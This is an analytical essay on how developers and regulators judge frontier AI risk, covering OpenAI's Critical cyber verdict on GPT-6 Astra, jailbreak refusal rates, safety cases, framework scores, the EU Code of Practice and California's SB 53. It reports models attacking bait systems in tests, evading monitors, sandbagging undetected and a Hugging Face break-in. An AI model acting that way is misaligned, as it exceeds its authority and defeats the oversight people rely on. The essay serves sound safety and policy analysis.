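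### GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks

OpenAI reached its verdict on GPT-6 Astra in two stages. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that preliminary tests and expert assessments could not rule out the Critical level. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human help;
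- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later.

| Step in the argument | Support |
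|---|---|
| Astra can turn known flaws into working attacks | Tested: it scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark, though it may have seen some of the material in training |
| It can also do this with recent flaws | Tested on 20 serious flaws in V8, a browser component, disclosed between June and August 2026 |
| It can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software | Tested by experts on a browser and an operating system |
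| It can do so in many critical systems | Argued from these cases |
| Severe harm could come from malicious users or from unauthorised actions by the model itself | Argued |
| The safeguards reduce both risks enough for release | Partly tested; how much is enough is assumed |

The conclusion about capability is the better supported half of the argument. Astra broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running it, and inferring capability from a positive result like this requires few further assumptions. If OpenAI was wrong to generalise from two kinds of software to many, the mistake made it too cautious.

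The decision to release Astra also depends on assumptions about its other safeguards and how often attackers can try to get round them. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses other safeguards, including filters and account monitoring. If a filter stopped 99% of the harmful answers Astra still gave, about 0.085% of attempts would succeed. Someone who made ten independent attempts would have less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, but someone who made 1,000 would have about a 57% chance. Whether the safeguards are sufficient therefore depends on how many attempts attackers can make before OpenAI notices and stops them.

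OpenAI also gives only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first. This directly reduces the number of potential attackers, which no capability test measures. It is probably the easiest safeguard to justify without a risk model, as long as OpenAI chooses the testers well and the restrictions hold.

To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI used hard tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and added surrounding systems as bait, which a model might attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI reduced a failure it already knew about. Monitoring is supposed to catch other failures, but according to Astra's system card, the model could sometimes evade internal monitors when instructed to carry out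 sabotage.

### Acting as if a threshold were crossed

In August, OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical before it knew whether the model was. Anthropic has long done the same with CB-1. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 records that the company applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule out the relevant uplift. This rule needs very little modelling if the safeguards are cheap compared with the harm. They are worth having when

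*p* > *C* ÷ *H*

Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, *C* the cost of the safeguards, and *H* the expected harm they would prevent if it does. If the safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent 50 units of harm in that case, they are worth having if *p* is above 2%. Someone who puts *p* at 10% and someone who puts it at 90% can therefore agree on the decision. But they still need a rough estimate of *H*, which depends on the number of attackers, the damage they could do and how well the safeguards work.

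Much of the harm from an unnecessary precaution falls on ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic has blocked biology research when it could not tell whether the purpose was weapons or medicine, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. Some of that research may have been for vaccines.

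The rule becomes less useful as capability rises, because stronger responses sacrifice more. If the next response is to withhold a model, sacrificing 30 units to prevent the same loss of 50, *p* has to exceed 60%, and the people who put it at 10% no longer agree on the response with those who put it at 90%. A threshold also stops distinguishing between models once developers treat every new one as having crossed it. Anthropic now applies CB-1 even to Haiku 5.5, its small and fast model.

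How long a developer must rely on the rule depends partly on how easy the capability is to test. OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a firm verdict in 25 days because a browser attack either works or fails on a test computer. Anthropic cannot ask novices to make a real weapon, so its uncertainty about CB-1 has lasted through several generations of models.

### Arguing that a system cannot cause the harm

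The verdict on CB-2 is an inability argument, which holds that the model cannot give a kind of help that attackers need. Such an argument requires an upper bound on the model's capability, which Barnett and Thiergart say evaluations cannot provide. It also requires that attackers have no other way to cause the harm that avoids the step the model cannot help with.

Trials by experts can only partly fill the gap. If a hypothetical model could give decisive help with 20% of the research problems in a field, experts who tested it on eight random problems would have about a 17% chance of seeing no decisive help. Testing more problems would lower that chance, unless the model was deliberately underperforming. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring.

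A mistaken inability argument is more dangerous than an unnecessary precaution because the developer may leave out safeguards, and the resulting harm falls on other people. Anthropic reduced this risk by restricting Opus 5.5's use in biology research that could serve good or harmful ends, even though it had judged the model below CB-2. It did not apply these broader restrictions to Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, so the safety of their release depends more on that judgment being right.

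Arguments that a model is incapable of something dangerous lose their evidence when the model passes the tests they rely on. By February 2026, Claude models had reached the top scores on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members for its verdict on automated AI research. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic could again cite a test with room for higher scores. The model solved 55.8% of a set of engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. The company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would solve about 85%, a judgement that critics can at least dispute.

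Anthropic has withdrawn an assurance about the biological risk of its models. In September 2026, it reported on attempts to misuse them. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026) reports the company's statement that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but that it "cannot make that same assurance" about its current models. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

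Unlike tests of the model, such monitoring provides some information about who might try to misuse it, but it does not reveal what people intend. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic described its five biological cases as evidence of capability, not proof that anyone would use that capability for weapons.

### Safety cases

A developer that can no longer argue that its model is incapable of causing harm may argue instead that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It can combine all three kinds of argument.

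Anthropic's recent risk reports come close to this form. The company adopted a new version of its framework in February 2026. According to *Section 2* of online notes on its Claude Mythos Preview model, the new version puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that the threat modelling is sufficient. Stating the claim about threat modelling is especially valuable because any estimate of risk depends on it, and authors often leave it out.

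Most of the headings express likelihood in words, so two readers can accept the same claims and still estimate very different risks. Anthropic claims that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If one reader takes these phrases to mean 5% and 60%, the chance that such misalignment exists and nothing mitigates the harm is 2%. If another takes them to mean 1% and 80%, the chance is 0.2%, a tenth as high.

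A risk model can remove this ambiguity, but it usually lacks the supporting evidence and arguments that a safety case can supply. Suppose a developer claims that an AI model will cause less than $5 million of expected harm a year. The risk model shows how the total is calculated from its factors. The safety case gives the evidence for each figure and separate arguments that the factors are the right ones and that $5 million of harm is acceptable. If a reviewer rejects the evidence about attackers, everyone can see which part of the argument fails and recalculate the total.

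OpenAI now also has to justify training, because the Critical threshold applies before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) connects this need with both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities. In September, OpenAI said that large training runs wait until their environment meets higher safety and security standards. It had restarted one on this basis on 28 August. For future models, it called for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour and a willingness to slow down if protections are insufficient. These conditions could form the top level of a safety case for training. To complete the case, OpenAI would have to state how strong the evidence must be and why that is enough.

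### How much the frameworks specify

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The assessors drew the criteria from risk management in AI and in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on every criterion and supported each score with quotations and reasons. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

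| Part of risk management | Median company | Best practice on every criterion combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks, which includes risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the strongest commitment that any of the 12 had made on each criterion. Even then, it would score below 50% on identifying and analysing risks, so companies cannot fill these gaps just by copying each other. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them.

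The assessors want thresholds set in pairs. If a measure of danger reaches one level, a measure of the safeguards must reach another, and a risk model should show that the remaining risk is tolerable. For Astra, OpenAI would have to state in advance what refusal rate a Critical model needs and why. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a refusal rate of 91.5% is enough, though it is clearly better than 59%.

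The assessors also criticise companies for measuring risk relative to their competitors. If five successive releases each add 20% to the existing risk, each developer can call its own addition modest, but the total risk grows to about 2.5 times its original level.

All six authors worked on the assessment at SaferAI, which builds its own risk models, and they took their standard from an earlier proposal led by one of them, so the assessment was not neutral. A company that thinks quantitative models of AI risk are too unreliable will score badly by that standard, however careful it is. The assessors also looked for written commitments but did not judge their quality or whether companies keep them. The scores show how far the documents depart from one well-developed view of risk management, and are of little use for judging which company is safest. Readers who hold another view can use the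 published reasons to rescore the frameworks.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A provider can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice, under which it must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets stated criteria. Measure 3.3 of the Code requires signatories to use risk modelling methods that are at least state of the art. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define the state of the art and that specialists disagree about what it is.

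Under the Code, signatories should make a separate estimate of the probability and severity of harm, but it can be qualitative. A signatory could therefore describe a path from capability to harm in detail and call the result "unlikely" but "high impact". The company would still have to write down the path, which many frameworks leave out, but verbal probabilities such as "unlikely" would remain ambiguous.

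California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That definition is causal, but the law leaves developers to work out how their thresholds relate to it.

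A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the law is unclear on what counts as a violation. The threat of fines could discourage developers from making the precise commitments that assessors want. A company that promises a 95% refusal rate and achieves 91.5% has plainly broken its promise, but it could probably defend either figure if it had promised only "appropriate" safeguards. The EU's approach reduces this problem by specifying some of a framework's content, but only if regulators are willing to reject a poor risk model.

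### How much evidence should come before regulation

SB 53 followed a dispute about whether governments knew enough to regulate. In 2024, Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered models because of their size and cost, whether or not people used them in high-risk settings. He also objected that it lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

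That year, researchers including Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang argued more generally in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that scientists' understanding of AI risks was too limited and too divided to guide policy well. They recommended research on how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology, more transparency from developers, and a plan set in advance for how policy should respond to possible findings. They worried that rules based on mistaken ideas of danger would burden useful work without making anyone safer.

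Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence can become a reason never to act. Developers control much of the information about their own systems, and researchers tend to study the harms that are easiest to measure. The paper cites tobacco companies, which called for more research long after the dangers of smoking were well established. It proposes that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document systems and report incidents.

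The two positions differ partly on how easily governments can correct a mistaken rule and on whether decisive evidence will arrive in time. Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of being real and, if real, causes 100 units of harm a year. A rule would prevent all of that harm but impose losses equal to 10 units a year. A study will establish after one year whether the danger is real.

| Policy | Expected net benefit over ten years |
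|---|---|
| Adopt a rule now that nobody can repeal | 100 |
| Wait for the study, then adopt the rule only if the danger is real | 162 |
| Adopt the rule now and repeal it if the study finds no danger | 172 |
| Wait for a study that never gives an answer | 0 |

Waiting for the study is better than imposing a permanent rule but worse than imposing one that the government can repeal. If the study never gives an answer, even the permanent rule is better than waiting. People who want more evidence first can fairly point out that governments seldom repeal rules promptly. Their opponents can reply that for catastrophes the decisive study may never come, because years without an attack are only weak evidence that a system is safe.

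Both sides support transparency, which imposes a relatively small burden and produces evidence. After the veto, Newsom asked a group led by Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for advice. Their 2025 report recommended more disclosure, whistleblower protection and an incident reporting system, and SB 53 adopted versions of all three. Disclosure will do more to settle the dispute if developers have to publish their evidence about attackers and safeguards as well as their test scores. The causal links involving attackers and safeguards had the least support in the decisions on Opus 5.5 and Astra.
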